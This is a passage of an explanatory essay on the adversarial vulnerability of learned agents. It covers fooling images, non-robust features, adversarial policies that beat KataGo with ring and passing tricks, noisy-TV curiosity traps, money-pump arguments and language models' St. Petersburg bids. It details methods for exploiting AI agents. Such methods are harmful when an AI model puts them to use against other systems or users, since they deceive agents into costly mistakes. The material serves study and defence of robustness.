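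This took fewer than 50 rounds to produce static that a network for reading handwritten digits classified as particular digits with 99.99% confidence. A network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories was harder to fool. After 20,000 rounds, its median confidence across categories was about 22%, though static for 45 of the categories reached 99% or more. A second method, which generated regular patterns instead of separate pixels, reached a median of 88% in 5,000 rounds.

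People who knew the intended category could often see what the network had responded to. For "baseball", the search produced red stitching on a white background, which distinguishes baseballs from the other categories, but it didn't produce a ball. For "starfish", it produced the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Repeating a feature often made the network slightly more confident.

This is the closest parallel in image classification to an input designed to look valuable. A fraudulent listing can likewise have the badge, reviews and sales figures that distinguish good kettles without offering a decent kettle. Its author doesn't have to make it resemble any honest listing.

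Nguyen and colleagues tried to fix the problem by retraining the networks with an extra category for fooling images. This did not help with digits, because after each of fifteen rounds the search found new images that fooled the latest network. For photographs, one round reduced the network's median confidence in new fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%.

However, the retrained photograph network had partly learned to recognise how the images were made. When given 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred with the same kind of pattern generator, it put 45 of them in the new category. A shopping agent trained in this way might reject honest listings written in a style that fraudsters favour, and still accept a fraud written in a different style.

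Another suggestion was to use a model that also estimates how likely the picture is, and to trust its classification less when the picture is improbable. They could not test this on large photographs with the models of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a model that had learned the distribution of handwritten digits, and adversarial changes still fooled it 97.5% of the time. Their test used altered digits, however, which look far more probable than static. An agent could similarly distrust unusual offers, but it would then distrust genuine bargains, which are also unusual.

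### Labels that look wrong but teach the right lesson

It is tempting to conclude that a fooled network has learned nonsense. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested a different explanation, that adversarial changes exploit patterns which really do predict the category. Their main experiment went as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs.
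2. Take a photograph from the training set, such as one of a dog, and choose a new category, such as "cat".
3. Alter the photograph slightly so that the network classifies it as a cat. A person still sees a dog.
4. Label the altered photograph "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
5. Train a new network on these apparently mislabelled photographs alone, and test it on ordinary ones with the correct labels.

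They chose each new category at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other. Under the fixed rule, every dog might become a "cat" and every cat a "ship". The table shows the new network's accuracy on ordinary photographs.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 (ten categories of tiny picture) | Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
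| Altered, new label at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Under the fixed rule, a network that relied on what people can see would learn to call dogs "cats" and would misclassify ordinary photographs. The new network scored far better than either, so the alterations must have contained something that ordinary photographs of cats also contain.

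Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features. A feature is *useful* if it correlates positively with the correct answer, and *robustly useful* if the correlation stays positive after an attacker has made the worst change allowed.

The trust badge shows how a feature can be useful without being robust. Suppose half the sellers in a marketplace are good, and the badge appears on 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Let y be +1 for a good seller and −1 for a bad one, and let f be +1 if the seller has a badge and −1 if not. The average of y × f is 0.8, so the badge is useful. If every bad seller then buys a badge, the average stays at 0.8 for good sellers but falls to −1 for bad ones. The overall average is now −0.1, so the badge is not robust. An agent that relied on the badge in the original marketplace made no statistical mistake, and the same may be true of a network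 that relies on faint patterns in cat photographs.

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took a network that already resisted adversarial changes and used it to build training images containing mainly the features it relied on. Ordinary training on those images produced a considerably more robust network, so part of the weakness comes from the data rather than the training method.

Non-robust features don't explain all adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't exploit these features and can't teach a new network to classify ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as the experiment suggests, because if they were, a network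 should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers.

A blind spot carries no information, so an agent's designer should be able to remove it without losing accuracy on honest inputs. Removing a non-robust feature does reduce accuracy, just as a trading program would predict less accurately if it ignored the order book.

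### How robust are image classifiers now?

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training. For each training picture, developers look for the allowed change that does the most harm, and train the network to classify the altered picture correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to reduce the error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network erred, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

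The leaderboard RobustBench compares networks trained in this way by attacking them with a standard set of methods. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's entries with ordinary networks. The table gives the paper's figures for the most robust network on each of two collections of photographs.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change allowed to each pixel | 8/255 (about 3%) | 4/255 (about 1.6%) |
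| Correct under attack | 75.28% | 62.12% |
| Correct on unaltered pictures | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| Best ordinary network, unaltered pictures | 99.5% | 91.0% |

Even the best of these defences therefore fail on a quarter of tiny pictures and more than a third of larger ones when the pictures are altered in ways people barely notice. The defended networks also make more mistakes than ordinary ones on unaltered pictures. Some of that difference comes from comparing different designs, but Bunzel found that robust networks were about eight percentage points less accurate, on average, than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better defences may exist.

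More training data improves robustness only slowly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) examined models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images and found that robustness grows roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. Data quality and model size mattered more than the type of training.

Salvatore and colleagues trace the difficulty to how many pictures a network will classify as, say, a cat. They adjusted random static until the network was at least 90% confident in the category, then measured in how many independent directions the resulting pictures varied. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. Real photographs of one category varied substantially in about 10 directions, while the pictures that an ordinary network assigned to that category varied in about 3,060. A set that large fills nearly all the space of possible pictures,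 so almost any picture is close to one that the network wrongly classifies as a cat.

Across 18 networks, the more robust ones accepted smaller sets, though the most robust still allowed about 250 directions. This correlation is backed by a simplified geometric model, but it doesn't prove that shrinking the set would make a network robust. In the most robust networks, for the few categories with the smallest sets, the search produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer instead of static. An agent with a value estimate like that would be hard to exploit, because the easiest way to get a high estimate would be to offer something good.

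A classifier that resists small changes to an image may still judge unfamiliar images differently from people. Reznik (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between two categories for each image. Four classifiers predicted individual choices with 48.6% to 51.3% accuracy, which is about chance, while the majority view of the other participants predicted them at least 85% of the time. The design partly explains the low scores, because when two classifiers disagree, at most one can match a person's answer. Still, people largely agreed with one another, and none of the four classifiers matched their choices noticeably more often than the others.

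### Where the comparison breaks down

In both cases, an attacker searches for inputs on which a learned score is wrong. But a classifier's probabilities can't exceed 1. Suppose a seller offers an agent a $5 item for $1. If the seller can influence only the agent's estimate of the probability that he is honest, the agent will never expect to gain more than $4. A seller who can also influence the estimated payoff faces no such limit.

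Designers could also bound value estimates, as the logistic function bounds a classifier's raw score. The agent would still prefer a fraudulent kettle that scores 60 to a genuine one that scores 10, because bounding the scores this way preserves their order. The bound matters when the agent weighs a payoff against a small probability, as it does with a mugger.

For the same reason, low confidence protects a classifier better than it protects an agent. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a type of network that responds only to inputs close to patterns it has learned. It misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%, so users would know to ignore those answers. If an agent gives a seller's promise of $1,000 in value a 1.2% chance of being true, it calculates an expected value of $12 and may well buy at a lower price.

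Another difference is that an altered image can keep the original's label, while these inputs often have no label that can safely be copied. A dog with slightly altered pixels is still a dog, and adversarial training depends on this. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the method as replacing the person who labels pictures with a rule that copies the label from a nearby point. The same rule works for some product listings. Tang and colleagues could measure the effect of a false sales claim because adding it didn't change how useful the product was. In general, though, a small change to a text can greatly change the right answer, as when "with a lid" becomes "without a lid". And an offer of 10¹⁸ happy days has no nearby label to copy, because nobody has established the value of a similar offer.

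Pascal's mugging differs most from adversarial examples, because it can succeed even when the agent has perceived everything correctly. Even if Bostrom's Pascal is exactly right about how unlikely the mugger is to keep his promise, he hands over his wallet, because the promised reward is large enough to outweigh its low probability. Pascal would label the mugger dishonest with near certainty, as would a classifier choosing between "honest" and "dishonest".

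Pascal's estimate of the offer matches its expected value under the correct probabilities, so he hasn't overvalued it. The mugger has exploited his decision rule itself, unless those who accept fanaticism are right and Pascal has made a good bargain.

### Which defences carry over?

Developers of learned agents can adopt the practice of searching for inputs that cause failures. Good performance on a thousand ordinary listings, like good performance on images with random noise, is weak evidence of how an agent will handle inputs chosen by an attacker. Training on random noise is also a poor substitute for training on attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues found that networks trained with random noise still misclassified between 86% and 90% of adversarial digits.

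Adversarial training carries over from image classifiers when developers can specify changes to the input that don't affect an option's true value. To do this they need a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. For images, the threat model usually limits how much each pixel can change. For a shopping agent, it might let the seller rewrite any claim that nobody checks, but not the price or the shop's own records. Developers could then search for rewordings that raise the agent's estimate of a bad product, and train the agent to keep its original estimate. The agent would lose some accuracy, because some unchecked claims are true and useful. An adaptive attacker would also look for changes that the threat model left out.

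Combining several models is a weak defence. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the answers of twelve networks, and adversarial digits still fooled the group 91.1% of the time. Digits designed to fool only one member fooled the group 87.9% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues averaged three networks and still found fooling images for 231 of 1,000 categories with at least 90% confidence. These results count against Razdan's suggestion of using a committee of agents, unless its members have learned to rely on different evidence.

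An agent can also look for more evidence before it acts, which an image classifier usually can't do. It can compare a seller's sales figures with the shop's records, which the seller can't edit, or buy one kettle before it orders fifty. Such checks help against false claims about the world, but they would not have helped Pascal, who already doubted the mugger. He needed a different utility function or decision rule, and research on image classifiers gives no guidance about which to choose.

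## Do highly trained game-playing agents have such weaknesses?

Researchers have used modest resources to beat highly trained game-playing agents, including one that plays Go far better than any person. Like many game-playing agents, these learned by self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself that are trying to win, so training should already have exposed the attacks that work. Games should also be safer for a learned agent than marketplaces are, because the rules limit what an opponent can do, and every win is worth the same, so the opponent can't promise an enormous payoff.

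### Altered pictures in Atari games

Early attacks on game-playing agents used a method developed for attacking image classifiers. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play four Atari games from the screen image. They then altered each image slightly before it reached the agent, using Goodfellow and colleagues' single step along the sign of the gradient.

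In many cases, changing each pixel by at most a thousandth of the brightness range cut the agent's score by half or more. That is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary digital image, so saving the image in the usual format would erase the change, and an attacker would need access to the network's numerical input. Bigger changes to a few pixels did even more damage. In Pong, one such change added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos, 2017), a similar study, found that designed changes were about ten times as effective as random noise.

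Some of Huang and colleagues' agents used a method called DQN, which estimates the total future reward from each possible action and takes the action with the highest estimate. An altered picture makes such an agent choose badly by causing it to give a worse action the highest estimate. The other agents' networks output a probability for each action directly, so an attack changes their policy without going through a value estimate. All the agents were vulnerable, but the DQN agents were more so, especially to tiny changes spread over the whole picture.

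### A blocker that wins by lying down

Most attackers can't directly edit an agent's observations. A pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car but can't add noise to the pixels in its camera. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) therefore asked in *Adversarial Policies* whether an opponent could produce harmful observations just by how it moved.

Gleave and colleagues used contests between simulated robots. In one, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Other researchers had trained the robots by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave's team froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long. The new blocker fell to the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, but the runner lost 86% of the games, compared with 47% against an ordinary blocker.

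The researchers then hid the blocker from the runner by replacing its observed position with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner now won 99% of games against the fallen blocker. Against the ordinary blocker, hiding the opponent raised the runner's losses from 47% of games to 78%. The fallen blocker must therefore have won through what the runner saw, since it was hardly in the way.

Blockers that stayed limp or moved at random won less than 1% of games, so the particular postures found in training disrupted the runner, not just the presence of an unusual opponent. These postures also produced activity in the runner's network unlike anything an ordinary opponent caused.

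Gleave and colleagues contrast the runner with an ideal Bayesian agent, which never expects to do worse by observing more, because it can always ignore what it learns. The runner had learned to respond to its opponent's position, which usually helped, but not when to ignore it. This is a failure of the runner's policy, the network that turns observations directly into movements. The experiments measured those movements, not any estimate of the runner's chance of winning.

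Training the runner further against the fallen blocker reduced that blocker's win rate to about 10%. A runner trained only against the fallen blocker lost the ability to beat the ordinary one, but a runner trained against both kept most of its skill. Gleave and colleagues then trained new blockers against the improved runners. These won at least as often as the first fallen blocker had, but they did so by lying where the runner would trip over them. The extra training may therefore have removed some of the runner's confusion, even though the runner still lost to the new blockers.

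These robots were still worse than people at such tasks, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill.

### How an adversary learned to beat KataGo

KataGo is the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, so lack of skill can't explain its failures. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

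The main outputs of KataGo's neural network are a policy, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and a value estimate, which gives the chance of winning from the current position. KataGo uses both to search through possible continuations before it moves. Search is measured in visits, each of which extends it by roughly one position. Without search, KataGo plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human.

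Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could feed positions to KataGo's network and read its outputs, but couldn't see its weights. The adversary started with random weights and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, and the researchers moved it to stronger ones as it began to win.

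The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It left stray stones in areas KataGo controlled and induced KataGo to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo was using, KataGo lost the territory around those stones. Without search, KataGo follows its policy output, so this was again a failure of policy. People usually remove such hopeless stones before scoring, so the win looks like a technicality.

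Wang and colleagues next gave KataGo a rule against passing while the result could still change. The first adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The team trained a new adversary against this patched version, and it exploited a weakness unrelated to passing.

The new adversary places a group of stones and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a large ring of stones. The adversary then closes in on the ring, and KataGo fails to defend it before the adversary can capture the whole ring. The table shows how often this worked.

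| KataGo's search per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | Original | 50 | 72% |

Extra search helped KataGo, but a search of ten million visits takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary did not learn to play Go well, and it loses to human amateurs.

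People can use the same weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the ring to beat several other strong Go programs. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won just 6.1% of its games against one of those programs and 3.5% against another.

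### What KataGo estimated while it was losing

KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of a typical game against this adversary. The estimate then collapsed, often one move before the adversary captured the ring. In some games it swung wildly before settling on a predicted loss. The adversary's estimates were less confident and changed more slowly.

With 4,096 visits, the original KataGo won fewer than 3% of these games, so an estimate that it had a 99% chance of beating this opponent was about 96 percentage points too high. The adversary had steered the game into positions that KataGo greatly overvalued. This is the clearest case of an overvalued input among the game-playing agents.

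For much of the game, however, KataGo's position may not have been bad. The adversary is a weak player, and a person could have defended the ring easily, so a sound player in KataGo's place might well have had a 99% chance of winning. KataGo's error at that stage was failing to predict that it would neglect the ring. By the time the adversary was one or two moves from capturing the ring, it was presumably beyond saving, and a high estimate was wrong for any player.

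The value and policy errors reinforce each other here. An agent that does not detect a danger to a group has no reason to defend it, and a search that relies on the same network can miss the danger too. However, more search made KataGo's estimates of the decisive positions more accurate, which fits its better results in the table.

Self-play may explain why KataGo never learned about the danger. Its value estimate is trained to predict who wins when KataGo plays itself. If neither copy has learned to attack a ring, the ring usually survives, and the high estimate turns out to be right. Similarly, the shopping agent's belief about sellers without a badge persisted because the agent never bought from them. In theory, an idealised form of self-play ends in a strategy that nobody can exploit, but KataGo's training had not reached that point.

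Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity on positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed a ring or left it open. In one of the later layers, a few channels responded very differently to the two positions, while earlier layers showed no comparable difference. Training KataGo on ring positions changed its activity in a similar way, so these channels seem to be involved in the mistake. The weakness fits much of Casper's Achilles Heel hypothesis, although nobody introduced it deliberately.

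### Defences that stopped only the old attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which an opponent was attacking a ring. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing rings.

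In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested two other defences as well as this one, for which KataGo had by then trained longer on ring positions. They trained new adversaries against each defended program, as an adaptive attacker would. The table gives the main results.

| Defended program | Attack | KataGo-style search per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
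| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 visits | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last adversary in the series | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a newly trained adversary | 512 visits | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the same new adversary | 4,096 visits | 4% |
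| New program with a transformer | Ring | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The gift attack was a new discovery. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently expecting to take one back. But the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, and a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost is saved. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves that the rule forbids. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

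The December 2023 version also remained vulnerable to rings. The adversary that had won 65% of games at 4,096 visits won 27% at 65,536 visits, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training games. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary that beat the May 2024 version. It won by making KataGo build a larger, more oblong ring.

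For their second defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. With at least 16 visits per move, each defender usually beat every adversary from earlier rounds. But the last defender often lost to a new adversary that had not trained against the intermediate versions, and whose training took less than 5% as much computation as the defender's. To a person, the new rings differ only slightly from the old ones and are no harder to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned to defend against particular rings without learning a general defence.

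This defence did make KataGo harder to attack. Raising the defender's search from 512 to 4,096 visits cut the new adversary's win rate from 81% to 4%, and further training brought little improvement. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them during the nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a faster way of finding varied attacks might eventually produce a secure Go program.

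The third defence used a different network design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Its developer had proposed that such a network learns a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a transformer, which lets distant parts of the board influence each other directly. The program reached about the level of the best human players and won two of three games against professionals, but it also lost to attacks that used rings. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of games even to Wang and colleagues' original adversary, which had never trained against it.

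The weakness therefore does not require a convolutional design. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because an agent that plays only opponents like itself may never explore certain positions. Training against a varied population of opponents might help, but they did not test this. The newest KataGo version they used dates from May 2024, so later versions may be harder to beat.

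### Attacks in other games

Go might be an unusually bad case, and more recent work has looked for similar weaknesses elsewhere. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied an adversary that removes some of the moves available to an agent trained by self-play. The experiments covered five training methods and seven games, most of them far smaller than Go. Within one family of poker games, the adversary's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times in a version with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. The agents did not recover even with extended training.

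This attack can hurt even an agent that values every option correctly, because it removes the good options when they matter most. It also assumes an unusually powerful attacker, since a poker player can't normally stop an opponent from folding. The nearest equivalent for a shopping agent would be a marketplace that hides the best kettle from its search results.

An attacker may be able to find an agent's weaknesses without training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for game settings in which an agent makes mistakes. It needs no gradients or training, and it does not depend on how the agent's network is built. Developers could use the same search to find weaknesses before an attacker does.

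### The noisy television

An agent can also get stuck without an opponent. Many tasks give no reward until the agent has done a long series of things correctly, so researchers sometimes add a reward for curiosity. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the error in the agent's predictions:

reward = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here x is what the agent observes now, a is its action and x′ is what it observes next. The function φ condenses x′ into a list of features, and f is the agent's prediction of those features. The reward is high when the prediction is poor, as it usually is in a place the agent has rarely visited. As the agent learns to predict that place, the reward falls and the agent gets more reward by moving on.

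A curiosity reward can work very well. An agent with no other reward got through 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.*, because new parts of the game are hard to predict. In a maze with nine rooms, an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while agents that also received the curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

The trouble comes from things that stay unpredictable. Suppose a television switches at random among 16 equally likely channels. Even an agent that understands the television perfectly can assign the next channel a probability of only 1/16. If its reward is surprise, defined as the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it assigned to the outcome, it gets 4 bits at every switch, no matter how long it watches. A new room might give more reward on the first visit, but soon it gives almost none.

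Burda and colleagues put a television like this in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, from OpenAI, where several of the researchers worked, compares a trapped agent to a gambler at a slot machine.

This agent expects more reward from the television and gets it, so unlike KataGo, it need not misjudge anything. Its policy is a sensible way to collect that reward. The fault is in the reward, which uses unpredictability as a proxy for having something to learn. The television is overvalued by the standard of what the designers wanted, and an adversary who knew about the reward could put one wherever he wanted the agent to stop.

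One remedy, proposed in 1991, is to reward the agent for the *fall* in its prediction error. A random television gives no reward once the agent has learned all it can, because further watching doesn't improve its predictions. Calculating this reward takes a lot of computation in large environments. Another remedy is to predict only features that the agent's actions affect, so that it ignores a television it can't control. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that this fails once the agent has a remote control. Counting how often the agent has been in each situation works in small grids, but in a large environment almost every situation is new.

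*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) replaces the prediction task. The agent predicts what a second network, with fixed random weights, will output for an observation. The right answer involves no chance, so in principle the error is large only for unfamiliar observations. With this error as a reward, an agent beat the average human score on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are rare.

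*Beyond Surprise* (2023) found that a noisy television can distract an agent trained with this method, although OpenAI had called the method immune. In the paper's test, the agent could watch a television at any point in a maze, and the method gave its highest rewards for watching. This is probably because every new burst of static is an unfamiliar picture, even though the second network's response to it is fixed. Adding a memory, so that the agent was rewarded for new kinds of surprise, reduced the distraction, but that agent did only slightly better than one with no curiosity reward.

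*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reported that the problem was still open and returned to rewarding agents for improving their predictions. Pure noise should do little to distract such an agent, but an adversary might still keep it occupied with an endless supply of useless patterns it can learn.

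## Do language-model agents weigh stakes and probabilities as the theory assumes?

Game-playing agents learn to maximise an explicit number, such as the chance of winning. Language models learn mainly by predicting text and then by producing responses that graders rate highly, and that training doesn't require them to multiply stakes by probabilities when they act. If they don't, a mugger's promise of a vast reward may have little effect on them. According to one well-known argument, however, any sufficiently capable agent will end up acting in line with the expected-value rule.

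### The argument from exploitation

Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. It starts with an apple and pays a penny for each exchange. After three exchanges, it has its apple back and is three pennies poorer. A trader can keep repeating the cycle, as he could with Casper's envelope-switching agent. Philosophers call this a money pump.

An agent whose preferences meet four conditions will always act as if it were maximising expected utility:

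- Completeness: it can compare any two options, even if it is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up a certain B for a gamble between A and C when the risk of C is small enough, and keep B when the risk is large enough.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, adding the same chance of some third outcome to both doesn't change its preference.

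Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed the argument, which has two steps. First, an agent that breaks any of these conditions is vulnerable to trades that guarantee it a loss. Second, developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent, and a competent agent would not accept such trades. They conclude that advanced AI will meet all four conditions and act like an expected-utility maximiser, whether or not it calculates anything.

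Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects both steps. The first fails for continuity, because nobody has found a money pump against an agent that breaks only that condition. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a risk of some outcome, whether the risk is 10%, 1% or arbitrarily small. This is odd, but the agent reduces its risk in return for the penny, so the loss isn't guaranteed.

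An AI that assigned infinite disvalue to infinite suffering would behave this way, but Bales doubts that it would be an ideal victim for a mugger. If a stranger promised it infinite value for £100, it would have to consider whether the money could do more for the same cause elsewhere, since the stranger may be lying. This reply protects the agent only while it has a more promising use for the money. As with the equally likely opposite offer, the stranger only needs to make his story slightly more believable than the alternatives.

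The second step assumes that avoiding money pumps is worth the effort. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences like those in the fruit trades. An exploitable preference does no harm until someone knows about it and can offer the trades that exploit it. Removing every such preference takes effort that could have improved the agent in other ways, and perfect consistency across finely described situations is computationally intractable.

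Bales adds that people seldom exploit one another with money pumps. Fraudsters give their victims false information, and meeting the four conditions doesn't protect against that or against Pascal's mugging. Bostrom's Pascal can meet all four conditions, and he hands over his wallet because he maximises expected utility. If AI systems did come to maximise an unbounded utility function for fear of money pumps, they would be easier to mug.

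Even if the conclusion were true, it would predict very little, because some utility function fits any behaviour. The fruit trader, for example, could be an expected-utility maximiser who values a banana most at the first trade, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. Predicting what an agent will do also requires independent knowledge of what it values.

Bales accepts the weaker claim that competition will push capable systems towards *approximating* expected-utility maximisers, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. Offers of astronomical rewards are rare in ordinary use, so we can infer little from this pressure about how a system would respond to one. Experiments on existing models provide more direct evidence.

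### What language models bid for the St. Petersburg game

In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 language models to state, as a single number, the most they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. The game's prize doubles with every tails, and its expected value is infinite. The researchers queried each model ten times at temperature zero, which keeps random variation low, and thirty times at a temperature of 0.7, then took each model's median bid.

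At temperature 0, 25 of the 28 models made finite bids, and the median was $20. At temperature 0.7, 26 made finite bids, and the median was $10. Both medians are close to what people offer, so the models appear to bid on long shots about as cautiously as people do.

Huang and colleagues then altered the game in four ways. For each, earlier research on people suggested how a human bid would change, and the mathematics suggested an extreme bid that a simple calculator might give. The table shows how many models made that extreme bid at temperature zero.

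| Alteration | Expected human response | Extreme bid | Models at the extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game stops after 20 tosses | Bid less than for the full game | $21, the expected value | 25 of 28 |
| The player has $10,000 for 100 plays at one price | Bid more than for a single play, but under $100 | $100 a play, the most the player can afford | 15 of 28 |
| The player has $100, or $10,000 | Bid more when richer, but not everything | All the player's money | 13 of 28 |
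| The player is a crop sorter, a nurse or a computer manager | Bid more in the better-paid jobs | An infinite bid | 0 of 28 |

Infinite or unaffordable bids also counted as extreme. In the last test, 24 models avoided extreme bids but didn't raise their bids steadily with income the way the researchers expected people to.

The shortened game is the most revealing. Each of the 20 tosses adds $1 to the expected value, and the chance of getting no heads adds another $1, for a total of $21. Someone who pays $21 loses money 15 times out of 16. The price is fair only if the buyer gives full weight to prizes of about a million dollars that have a one-in-a-million chance. A model that bids $21 therefore does what the expected-value rule requires, even with very small probabilities.

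Yet the same models typically bid less for the full game, even though it always pays at least as much as the shortened one. If 20 tosses produce no heads, the shortened game pays $1,048,576, while the full game continues and pays at least twice that. A player with $1,000 who values money by its logarithm, as Daniel Bernoulli proposed, would pay about $10.95 for either version. A model that really valued the full game at $10 and the shortened one at $21 would be open to a money pump. A trader could buy the full game from it for $11, sell it the shortened one for $20, and leave it with a worse gamble and $9 less. Nobody has shown that the models would accept those trades. They bid on each game separately, with no money at stake, and gave only buying prices.

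The models bid low even though they could work out that the expected value is infinite. Huang and colleagues excluded models that couldn't, and in a further test they told the remaining 28 to calculate the expected value before bidding. At both temperatures, 23 still made finite bids. The models may have learned what a sensible person is supposed to offer from the many discussions of this famous puzzle in their training data. The shortened game has a finite expected value, so there they have an obvious number to bid instead. The experiment cannot identify the cause, and Huang and colleagues list several other possibilities, including safety training and the prominence of the mathematics.

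Asking the models to imagine being human raised the number of human-like responses to the four alterations from 13 to 27 out of 112 at temperature zero, but 73 responses stayed in the same category. The researchers also compared three basic Qwen models with versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. The extra training lowered 25 of 48 bids, but only 10 of 42 responses moved towards the human pattern.

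The human pattern comes from older studies that used different questions, so some of the mismatch may reflect the researchers' expectations. The researchers also switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models, which probably matters a good deal.

### Reasoning models and conversational models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found that models trained to reason come much closer to the expected-value rule than others do. They gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States three choices:

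- a 33% chance of 100, or a 34% chance of 96;
- an 80% chance of 5,000, or a certain 3,500;
- a 10% chance of 7, or a 20% chance of 4.

The expected values are 33 against 32.64, 4,000 against 3,500, and 0.70 against 0.80. An expected-value maximiser therefore takes the first option in the first two pairs and the second in the last. The researchers also turned each gain into a loss, swapped the order of the options, and varied whether they asked for an explanation. With all the variations, they asked each model 324 questions, ten times each.

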